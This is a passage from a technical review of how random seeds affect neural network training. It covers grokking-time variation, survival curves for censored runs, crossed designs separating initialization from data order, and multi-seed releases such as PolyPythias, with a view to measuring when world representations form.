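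The size of the weights also doesn't fully explain the delay. In another three runs, the researchers shrank all the weights by 10% at the moment of memorization. Under the law, this should have made grokking happen about 420 steps earlier. Instead, the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. The researchers suggest that the weights also have to change direction, which uniform shrinking does not do.

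### Estimates from 8% to 49%

The lowest estimate of seed variation comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026). Kataria trained simple networks without attention on modular addition and division, using one seed for each of 384 combinations of width, learning rate, weight decay and share of the examples used for training. Kataria then reran ten of these combinations with five seeds each to measure seed variation. The median coefficient of variation of the grokking time was 8%, and the stated maximum was 18%, at a setting with weak weight decay near the boundary where grokking starts to fail.

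The published table of these reruns does not match that maximum. No row has the settings given for the 18% case, and one fast setting has a coefficient of variation of 68%. Only four of that setting's five runs grokked, and its mean of 350 steps must leave out the failed run, because counting that run as the full budget of 150,000 steps would raise the mean to about 30,000. At another setting all five runs grokked at step 300, so the coefficient of variation is zero, but accuracy seems to have been recorded only every 100 steps. The median of 8% is therefore more trustworthy than either extreme.

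Kataria also attributes only 1% to 2% of the variance in log grokking time to initialization, but that share depends on how widely the settings vary. For example, if the seed changes log time with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10%, and the settings change it with a standard deviation of 1, the seed accounts for about 1% of the variance. The same seed variation would account for 20% if the standard deviation from the settings were 0.2, and for all of the variance if the settings were fixed.

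Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), the group behind the first-passage law, found much more variation in a second study, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the sums of 97 numbers. Five ordinary runs grokked after 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. The coefficient of variation is 49%, or 12% without the slowest run. For their main set of ten runs, the confidence interval around the mean implies a coefficient of roughly 30%.

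| Study | Runs | Quantity | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria | 5 at each of 10 settings | Steps to 95% test accuracy | 8% (median) |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage law | Up to 10 at one setting | Steps to 99% test accuracy | About 20% |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage law | 13 stated, perhaps 3 distinct | Fitted constant κ | 32% |
| Truong and colleagues, spectral entropy | 5 at one setting | Steps to 99% test accuracy | 49% |

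The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Kataria describes the reruns as differing in their initial weights. Each training step in those runs used all the training examples, so the order of the examples could not matter. In the first-passage experiments, the seed also determined which sums went into the training set. The spectral-entropy experiments used batches of 512 examples, which adds noise to the gradients.

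The amount of data may matter too. Both transformer studies used the same learning rate and weight decay, but the mean grokking time was about 14,400 steps with 20% of the sums and about 3,000 with 40%. This is close to Kataria's fitted rule for simpler networks, in which halving the training data roughly quadruples the grokking time. Training with barely enough data could plausibly also make the time more variable, but none of these studies tested that with many seeds.

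### Runs that did not grok

Some runs do not grok within their training budget, and a coefficient of variation calculated from the other runs excludes them. The spectral-entropy study reports that 28 of 30 seeds grokked, but that is not the success rate of ordinary training, which was ten out of ten.

The 30 runs were part of a test of what causes grokking. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's activations vary across directions, and it normally falls before the network groks. To hinder that fall, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's own throughout training. In the 30 runs they also rescaled the weights to track their size in ordinary training. Two runs had not grokked when training stopped at 50,000 steps. The other 28 grokked despite this interference, which gives a 95% interval of 78% to 99% for the share of networks that would do so.

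Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, found a failure to grok without such interference. They trained image-recognition networks on only 300 pictures from the Ising model, a simulated magnet made of a grid of spins that each point up or down. The networks classified each picture as coming from the ordered phase, where neighbouring spins tend to align, or the disordered phase. The researchers induced grokking by multiplying the initial weights by a constant. They used ten seeds for each constant, and one seed persistently failed to grok. On modular addition, all their seeds reached 100% accuracy.

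One failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.3% to 45%. It is also unclear how the run failed. Manning-Coe and colleagues count a run as grokking if it takes longer to get from fitting the training data to approaching its own best test accuracy than it took to fit the training data. A run could fail to meet this definition by generalizing early or by never generalizing well.

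### Requiring every seed to be delayed

The definition matters even more in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), which looked for the smallest transformer that groks on modular division. For each seed, Song and Ye measured the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, counting the delay as zero if test accuracy reached its threshold first. Their "grokking point" is the smallest model size at which the minimum delay over ten seeds is above zero.

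Taking the minimum means that a size does not count as grokking if even one of its ten seeds has no delay. If 90% of seeds are delayed at some size, ten seeds will all be delayed 35% of the time, and five seeds 59% of the time. Adding seeds can therefore stop a size from counting as grokking, but can never make it start to count. When Song and Ye used only five of their ten seeds, the classification changed for 76 of 1,736 combinations of model size and task.

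Requiring a delay in every seed suits a study of when grokking becomes consistent, but it is a poor measure of how often grokking occurs. On the largest task, division with 199 numbers, none of the 19 model sizes counted as grokking, yet 30 of the 190 runs had a delay, including seven of the ten seeds at one size. A study of world representations that required every seed to pass would have the same problem, so the share of seeds that pass is more informative.

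### Censoring and survival curves

When a run uses up its training budget without grokking, statisticians call its grokking time censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds that budget.

Suppose six runs would grok after 10,000, 15,000, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 90,000 steps, so the true mean is 35,000. Training is limited to 50,000 steps, so the slowest run stops before it groks, and a computer failure ends the 30,000-step run at step 20,000. The other four runs have a mean of 22,500, which is 36% too low. Counting the two unfinished runs as if they had grokked when they stopped gives a mean of 26,700, which is still too low.

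A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet grokked at each step. The usual estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, includes each run for as long as it was under observation. Whenever a run groks, the curve falls according to the number still under observation:

share not yet grokked = product over grokking times of (1 − runs that grok / runs under observation)

| Step | Runs under observation | Runs that grok | Share not yet grokked |
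|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 15,000 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 25,000 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 1 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |

The crashed run still counts at steps 10,000 and 15,000 because it had not grokked by then. The curve first drops below 50% at step 25,000, which is also when half of the six runs would have grokked if none had been cut short. It then stays at 22% until step 50,000. The curve can't show whether the remaining runs are slow or will never grok, and only longer training could help settle that.

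The method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how close it was to grokking. This holds for runs that ended because of a fixed budget or a random crash, but not for runs stopped early because they seemed unlikely to grok.

Censoring can also distort comparisons, because a slower condition usually has more runs that fail to grok before training ends. In the spectral-entropy study, the 28 intervention runs that grokked took 8,304 steps longer on average than ordinary runs. Two more had not grokked when training stopped. Counting them as if they had grokked at that point raises the average difference to about 10,100 steps, so the true difference is at least that large.

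Excluding unfinished runs can remove whole settings from the results. Song and Ye timed how long networks took to memorize random data, with ten seeds for each of 440 combinations of model size and task. They left out the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that didn't finish. Since only 335 combinations still had an average, no seed finished in the other 105, which accounts for 1,050 of the missing runs. The other 26 barely bias the remaining averages, but the slowest combinations are missing from the curve.

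Kataria fitted a survival model to all 356 completed runs, including 59 that had not grokked, assuming that grokking times follow a Weibull distribution. The fitted shape parameter was 1.4, which means that a run that has not yet grokked becomes more likely to do so at the next step as training continues. This value also implies a coefficient of variation of about 72% around the predicted time, nine times the median among the reruns. Most of that scatter must therefore come from effects of the settings that the model fails to capture, so the shape parameter is a poor measure of variation between seeds. Under a Weibull model, every run would also eventually grok, which may be false when weight decay is weak.

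### From grokking delays to probe onset

The percentages and the first-passage law depend on the grokking setup. In the law, the delay begins once the network has memorized its training data, which a network trained on millions of Othello games may never do. Weight decay may also be unnecessary for its board representation to form. Even among grokking experiments, the estimated spread ranges from 8% to 49%, so none of these figures can replace measuring when Othello networks form a board representation.

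The problems with measuring onset also apply to world representations. Late runs can account for most of the spread, unfinished runs bias the mean, and the result depends on whether researchers report the minimum, the mean or the share of seeds that pass the threshold. A survival curve works just as well if the event is a probe reaching a Probe Skill of 0.9.

Accuracy may be a reasonable guide to how much the timing of the internal change varies, at least in some tasks. In all ten ordinary runs of the spectral-entropy study, entropy fell sharply before grokking, by 1,020 steps on average. The confidence interval suggests that this lead varied by about 200 steps between seeds, compared with about 4,000 for the grokking time. Dating the runs by the fall in entropy would therefore have shown almost the same spread.

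The length of the lead depends on the task, however. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that networks learning modular addition gradually built up their internal features while test accuracy was flat. In the Ising networks, the features did not improve until the network generalized. A probe could therefore detect the solution before generalization in modular addition, but not in the Ising task.

The Ising networks also differed in what they encoded, and they differed more under the conditions that produced grokking. They were trained only to classify the phase, but most came to encode the picture's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. In the grokking runs, three seeds deviated noticeably, partly encoding the magnetization (the balance of up and down spins). With smaller initial weights, the networks learned without a long delay, and nearly all the final-layer neurons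 tracked the energy in every seed.

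## Initialization versus data order as the source of the variation

A new training seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the spread between ordinary runs can't show which matters more. Changing only the data order changed which algorithm some of the object-tracking models learned. But in the one-unit network of Arnaboldi and colleagues, different data barely changed the timing once the starting weights were the same. Kataria's estimate that initialization explains 1% to 2% of the variance in grokking time doesn't settle the question, because it compares initialization with training settings, not with data order.

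### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher chooses several initializations and several data orders, then trains a separate network for each combination. The table shows invented onset times, in thousands of steps.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 29 | 27 | 34 | 30 |
| Initialization B | 33 | 40 | 47 | 40 |
| Initialization C | 46 | 53 | 51 | 50 |
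| Average | 36 | 40 | 44 | 40 |

Networks with initialization A are 10 below the overall average, and those with order 1 are 4 below it. If the two effects simply added up, the network with both would have an onset time of 26. Its actual time is 29, and the difference of 3 is the interaction, the part that belongs to this particular combination:

onset time = overall average + initialization effect + order effect + interaction

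The squared effects, summed over the nine runs, are 600 for initialization, 96 for data order and 54 for the interaction, or 80%, 13% and 7% of the total. The estimate for new seeds is slightly different, because averages over only three runs still include some of the interaction. Correcting for this gives 79%, 10% and 11%.

Suppose that one seed had controlled both the initialization and the data order. The researcher would have trained only A with order 1, B with order 2 and C with order 3, and seen onset times of 29, 40 and 51. The differences could come entirely from the initializations or entirely from the data orders. With more seeds of the same kind, the researcher could estimate the total spread more precisely, but not how much of it came from each source.

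With one run per combination of initialization and data order, the estimated interaction also includes any other noise, such as dropout or rounding. Running each combination more than once separates the interaction from that noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that explore simulated maps, repeating each test to distinguish an agent's real strength on a map from luck.

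### Varying one source at a time

A cheaper design varies one source and holds the other fixed. On average, the variance between runs that differ only in initialization is the initialization part plus the interaction, and the variance between runs that differ only in data order is the order part plus the interaction. Both include the interaction, so:

interaction = variance (initialization only) + variance (order only) − variance (both)

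*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports how much the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when the seeds for both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization seed did, and 0.0072 when only the data order seed did. Varying only the initialization therefore produced 86% of the full variance, and varying only the data order produced 77%. These shares add up to 163%, which implies that about 63% of the variance comes from an interaction between the two sources, 23% from initialization alone, and 14% from data order alone. Each standard deviation comes from only five runs, so the true interaction could be much smaller.

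*The FID Lottery* found the same overlap among three sources of variation in image generators. Varying only the noise that the training method adds to images gave 77% of the full standard deviation in image quality, varying only the initialization gave 67%, and varying only the data order gave 51%. Most runs that differed only in data order were nearly identical, and a few bad runs produced the spread.

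The best-known experiment to vary both factors in full combination is from *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on four text-classification tasks, pairing each of 25 initializations with each of 25 data orders on three tasks and using 15 of each on the fourth. All runs started from the same pretrained model, so "initialization" covers only a new final layer with 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

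They concluded that the two sources contributed comparably. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over all 625 runs. The standard deviation averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same initialization and 6.7 among runs with the same data order, so fixing either source barely reduced the spread. By the formula above, each source alone accounted for less than 10% of the variance, and interaction or other noise accounted for about 86%. Some runs on this task failed and did little better than guessing, so much of the spread reflects which combinations failed.

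Dodge and colleagues also found significant differences between the best and worst seeds on every task. But the best and worst of 25 seeds will often look different even if all the seeds are equally good. Correcting for the number of possible pairs leaves only two of the eight comparisons significant, one for initialization and one for data order. The evidence that some initializations are good in general is stronger, because one initialization ranked in the top three on all four tasks. If rankings were random, the chance that at least one seed would do this is about 0.5%.

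Even a simple model can produce a large interaction between initialization and data order. In the waiting-time model, a feature starts with a small random strength, and noise from the early data pushes it up or down. An upward push speeds up onset if the feature starts out positive but delays it if the feature starts out negative, so no data order speeds up onset for every initialization. If the starting strength and the push vary equally, initialization and data order each explain 11% of the variance in onset time on their own, and their interaction explains the other 78%.

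### When data order stops deciding the outcome

A crossed design doesn't show when during training the data order matters. To find out, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps and made two copies. They trained both copies to the end on different data orders, with different random distortions of the images, and then blended the final weights W₁ and W₂:

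W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from one network to the other. The researchers measured the classification error at 30 points along this line and calculated the barrier:

barrier = highest error along the line − average error of the two networks

Copies counted as having reached the same low-error region if the barrier between them was below two percentage points. Copies made before any training had a high barrier in every design except the smallest, and their blends did no better than random guessing. For two networks trained on small images, the barrier disappeared when the copies were made after 1.5% and 3% of training. For two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, it took 16% and 20%. After those points, the data order no longer decided which region a network ended up in.

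Copies made later in training also have less time to drift apart, but the results for the small-image networks were the same when the researchers gave every pair of copies a full-length training run. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), copies from separately initialized runs had a barrier between them even when they saw the same data order after copying.

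Networks in the same region can still make different predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, branched small language models in a similar way and measured how much pooling two models' predictions lowers the loss below the models' average loss. This measure of disagreement is zero if the models agree completely. The table compares branched pairs with pairs that shared neither initialization nor data order, at six model sizes.

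| Share of training before the split | Disagreement compared with separate runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% to 104% |
| 2.5% | 83% to 97% |
| 12.5% | 66% to 72% |
| 62.5% | 25% to 38% |

The influence of data order faded gradually here. Each size had only one original run and one separate run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that changing both sources produced only about 4% more disagreement than changing the initialization alone. Changing either source alone was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the disagreement, as expected if their interaction dominates.

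### Tiny changes early in training

Even a change much smaller than a new data order can separate two runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on exactly the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier between the final networks. Reordering the neurons to match them up did not remove it, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their neurons. The effect of small changes shrank sharply within the first 0.5% of training. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced a barrier.

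In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) replaced one of the 256 texts in a single batch about 2% of the way through training a language model with 124 million parameters. They compared the result with an otherwise identical run for each of eight seeds. The final weights of the two runs differed by 44% of the usual distance between seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3% of the usual one. By 2% of the way through training, a small disturbance still moved the final weights but hardly affected which region they ended up in.

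When training is this sensitive at the start, changing either the initialization or the data order largely amounts to drawing a new random outcome, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the result. This may not hold for every outcome. Two networks can both encode the board even when the loss barrier between them is high, and onset time may depend on the initialization more regularly than the final weights do.

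### Pythia runs with separate seeds

The PolyPythias release includes 160-million-parameter models meant to separate the effects of initialization and data order. Three "data-seed" models should share their initial weights with the original Pythia-160M, and three "weight-seed" models should share its data order. Together with the original and the models in which both differ, they should have formed small crossed designs.

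*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the weight-seed models don't vary the initialization. Their step 0 files contain new random weights, but the original Pythia-160M weights had replaced these by step 1. The data-seed models share the original model's initial weights, but their data orders don't match those of the models meant to vary both initialization and data order. The released runs therefore don't form a crossed design.

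The mistake was effectively an accidental butterfly experiment. The weight-seed models had the same starting weights and data order as the original, but the optimizer seems to have kept a gradient computed from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original as the data-seed models were.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which texts move a model towards its final weights. It reports highly consistent patterns when only the initialization varies and somewhat more variation when the data order does. If it used the released weight-seed models, as its description suggests, it did not test the effect of initialization.

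Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different initial weights and the original data order. They tested how easily one model could pass a preference to another, rather than probing any of the models for a world state. They trained a "teacher" to favour an animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" on those lists. The table shows how often the student came to favour the animal more than every student in a control group did.

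| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control |
|---|---|
| The same model | 97% |
| Initial weights only | 47% |
| Data order only | 16% |
| Neither | 19% |

Shared initial weights seem to leave a lasting similarity that a shared data order does not. This is only indirect evidence about representations, and the result depends on how the students were trained. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage.

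### Packing and hardware

In the language models of van der Wal and colleagues, a new data order also changes which documents share a sequence, so the same sentence can follow different context. To isolate the effect of order, researchers can build the sequences once and then shuffle them. If training ends before one full pass through the data, a new order also changes which examples the model is trained on.

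Rounding differences between hardware set-ups can make training runs diverge even when the initialization and data-order seeds are the same. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original seeds and the same version of the training code, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Preferences transferred between the original and the copy only about as well as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders. A crossed experiment should therefore run every combination of initialization and data order on the same kind of hardware, with settings that make the arithmetic repeatable.

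### A crossed experiment on Othello

The Othello and Rubik's Cube studies do not appear to separate the effects of initialization and data order. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) trained transformers on chess with seeds that changed only the initialization, but it studied their loss curves, not whether they encoded the board. The object-tracking models show that data order can affect which algorithm a model learns, but they do not show how much of the variation between seeds it explains.

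A direct test could pair each of eight initializations with each of eight data orders on one fixed set of Othello games. At the speed Brodjian and colleagues reported, the 64 runs would take about 1,200 to 1,700 hours on one graphics card, or less if the board representation forms early enough for training to stop sooner. The researchers would fix the dropout seed, save checkpoints often, and record when Probe Skill first passes 0.9. They could then split the variance in onset time, final Probe Skill and Edit Index between initialization and data order. The initialization part would be estimated from only eight draws, so its standard deviation would be uncertain by a factor of about two.

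Running each combination a second time, with one initial weight changed very slightly, would help explain any interaction. If the onset time barely changed, the interaction would be a repeatable effect of that initialization and data order. If the onset time shifted by as much as the interaction, the cause would be general sensitivity to small changes.

The branching experiment could also use a probe instead of the barrier. Researchers would copy an Othello network at several steps before its board representation forms, train the copies on different data orders, and compare their onset times. If onset times varied widely among copies made at step 5,000 but very little among copies made at step 10,000, the timing would have become fixed between those steps.

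## Language models released with several seeds

Most research groups can't afford to train a language model ten times, but they can download sets of models that differ only in their seed. The best-studied set is PolyPythias, the retrained Pythia models of van der Wal and colleagues. Counting the original models, it includes ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and has 154 public checkpoints.

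Researchers can therefore follow one measurement through all fifty runs. Ten runs also give a much better estimate of the spread between seeds than three. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten runs, but its upper limit is 6.3 times the estimate with three. Researchers have mostly used these models to study grammar, word meaning and attention patterns. None of these is a changing world state, so the results are only indirect evidence about world representations.

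### Earlier and larger releases

Earlier releases covered fewer sizes. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, 25 runs of the BERT model, but only five have intermediate checkpoints, with none between the start of training and step 20,000. Because of that gap, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel could not check in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) whether MultiBERTs go through the early stages they had found in PolyPythias. A 2021 set of GPT-2 models by Karamcheti and colleagues has far more checkpoints but only five runs at each of two sizes.

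Two newer sets of models vary the architecture or the training data as well as the seed. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three architectures with the same six seeds, so that all three saw the same text at the same step. These runs lasted only 4,000 steps. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets. At every model size except the largest, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the training budget, so anything that forms later is visible in only one run.

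| Release | Seeds | Largest model | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 runs of Karamcheti and colleagues | 5 at each of 2 sizes | 355 million parameters | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs | 25 at one size | BERT-base | 28 for each of 5 runs |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 410 million | 154 per run |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 6 for each of 3 architectures | 169 million | 73 per run |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 3 for each of 25 datasets and 14 sizes | 1 billion | Over 30,000 in total |

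The one-billion-parameter models seem to be the largest that anyone has released with several seeds. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters in 2024 but did not publish the checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter model with and without an extra stage of training on artificial data, using three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so a study with one seed could have found either a decrease or an increase. Cost is the main obstacle to training with several seeds. *SPICE* (2026) uses one seed per configuration for this reason, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls repeated runs too expensive for measuring noise in large models.

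### Linguistic probes across ten seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for seven kinds of linguistic information: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, word meanings, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), sentiment and topic. Each probe first combined the activations h from all the layers into one vector:

combined activations = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

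Here L is the number of layers. The probe learned the layer weights α together with a linear classifier. Training minimized the classification loss plus a complexity penalty, because a probe without one can learn to map even random activations to the right labels.

They used two scores. The first, macro-F1, measures how well the probe identifies each class and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The second is the probe's total loss, including the penalty, divided by that of a probe on the untrained model. A ratio near 0 means that training made the information much easier to extract. The ratio does not correct for what a probe could infer from a word's identity alone, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

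Both scores began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off for most tasks near step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training. The curves were similar across seeds. They also had nearly the same shape across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for macro-F1, although larger models scored higher and the smallest ones were less stable later in training.

These curves show that different seeds learn about the same amount at about the same time, but not that they encode it in the same form. Since the probe can draw on any layer, two models could get the same score with the information in different layers. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions the probes used at successive checkpoints of the same run, but not between different seeds. That angle fell to about 20° by the end of training, so each run was settling on an encoding, but different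 seeds could still have settled on different encodings.

The angle roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000. Every run used the same learning-rate schedule, which may help keep their timing similar.

### Agreement on individual answers

Models with the same accuracy can still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

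κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree only as often as they would by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 from around step 10,000 to the end of training. If each question has four equally common answers, two models with this kappa would give different answers to about 37.5% of the questions, even if they were equally accurate.

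Agreement between seeds was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models were only starting to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models all began with the same wrong default answers. High agreement can therefore mean that none of the models has learned the task yet.

Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in next-token predictions. They compared five PolyPythias seeds at each size using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two models give every token the same probability:

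divergence = sum over tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

Here p and q are the probabilities from two models given the same preceding text. The average divergence went through four phases.

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Based on overall token frequency |
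| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Start to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Use repeated patterns in the text |

The models' loss fell throughout training, so they were improving between steps 256 and 2,000 even as they became less alike. The smallest models were about as different from one another at the end of training as at the start. For rare tokens, predictions differed more at the end than at the start. A world state depends on the preceding text, so the close agreement at step 256 does not indicate whether seeds will encode it similarly.

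Michaelov and colleagues report much more consistency. In their own models, the log-probabilities of words correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between different architectures. Part of the contrast comes from the measure. If one model is always more confident than another but ranks the words in the same way, their log-probabilities can be almost perfectly correlated while the divergence is large. The correlation also mostly reflects simple properties, since word frequency, the frequency of short phrases, and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities. Two models could therefore correlate very highly and still differ in how they track the situation a text describes.

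Averages can also hide differences between seeds. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested ten PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters on sentence pairs in which one sentence expressed a stereotype. The overall share of pairs in which a model favoured the stereotype differed by at most 3.94 percentage points between seeds, but for stereotypes about physical appearance it differed by up to 19.44 points.

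Some of that wider range could be noise, because a single category has fewer questions. If ten models each had a 60% chance of favouring the stereotype in each of 70 pairs, their scores would typically span about 18 points. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the large spread in their gender-bias scores to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between models. For board probes, averaging accuracy over all squares could hide differences between seeds on a few squares, but scoring each square separately would need many test games to limit the noise.

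### Training maps

Probes and test questions measure what a model has learned, but Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases of training in the weights. They calculated 14 statistics for every checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights and how much they varied. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few phases and estimates how likely a run is to move from one phase to another. The resulting sequence of phases is called a training map. With five phases, a typical run makes four transitions. The table shows the mean step at which each transition occurred and the standard deviation between seeds.

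| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

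At the four smaller sizes, seeds changed phase at similar times. At 160 million parameters, all ten runs made the first transition at the same checkpoint, so the standard deviation is zero, but the exact times could still differ by hundreds of steps.

The largest models varied far more, even though their row excludes two outlier runs. The standard deviation of the first transition is larger than its mean, which suggests most runs changed phase early and one or two very late. For example, seven runs at step 10,000 and one at step 74,000 would give the same mean and standard deviation.

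A model can learn early even if its weights go through a transition late. The linguistic probe scores of the largest models levelled off near step 10,000, well before the average first transition. The weight statistics describe the overall size and shape of the weights, which can change without affecting what a probe can read.

### Two outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs that had gone wrong by comparing final accuracy on four sets of questions. They flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Only two of the fifty runs were flagged, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, and these were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). If outliers were equally likely at every size, two of them would belong to the same size 18% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that larger models fail more often.

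With ten seeds, this rule can detect only rare failures. On any one task, at most one run can be more than two standard deviations below the mean, because a second would increase the standard deviation too much. If three runs failed equally badly, each would be only about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the rule would flag none of them. Failures may be common at some sizes, as they were in the addition experiments, so a study of world representations should plot every run.

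The training maps of the two outliers also differed. Ordinary runs passed through the five phases in order. The outliers entered the third phase too early, long before their scores got worse. They then skipped the fourth phase and later fell back to earlier ones as their accuracy dropped sharply.

Despite this early deviation, the maps reliably predicted a run's final accuracy only late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues based their predictions on the number of checkpoints a run had spent in each phase. With the full training map, these counts explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy among the largest models. With only part of the map, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction.

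They don't explain why. Perhaps an early deviation is easy to recognize only in hindsight. A run that enters the third phase early might just be fast. Its failure to reach the fourth phase becomes noticeable only once ordinary runs have reached it, which happens around step 73,000 on average but varies widely. Ordinary runs enter the last phase around step 114,000, shortly before the predictions become reliable.

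The 99% figure also depends heavily on one run. In the published values for individual seeds, which seem to be predicted scores, seed 4 is 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and seed 3 is only 0.6 below. Seed 4 alone would then account for about 80% of the variance. A method that recognized that run would look very accurate, even if it could not rank the others.

### Attention heads with similar timing

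Individual attention heads give a closer view of how the form of a solution varies. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on to continue repeated patterns. Trott scored each head by its average attention to the token just before the current one:

score = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)) / (n − 1)

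A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. Trott calculated the score for nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

The highest score rose sharply between about step 512 and step 2,000 in all the models. A single curve fitted to every size and seed explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level.

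The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A researcher who finds such a head in one seed can therefore expect to find one in another, but not necessarily in the same layer.

The evidence on timing is less precise than the smooth curves suggest. Trott used 16 checkpoints, nearly all from the first 1,000 steps, where each comes at about twice the step number of the one before. Onset times could therefore differ between seeds by almost a factor of two without the difference being visible. The average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size doesn't rule this out, because any curves that stay flat and then rise between the same two checkpoints will be highly correlated.

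In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used all 154 checkpoints of nine seeds of the smallest model to study how it distinguishes the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured how much the model's activations for the ambiguous word differed, then tested how well these differences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

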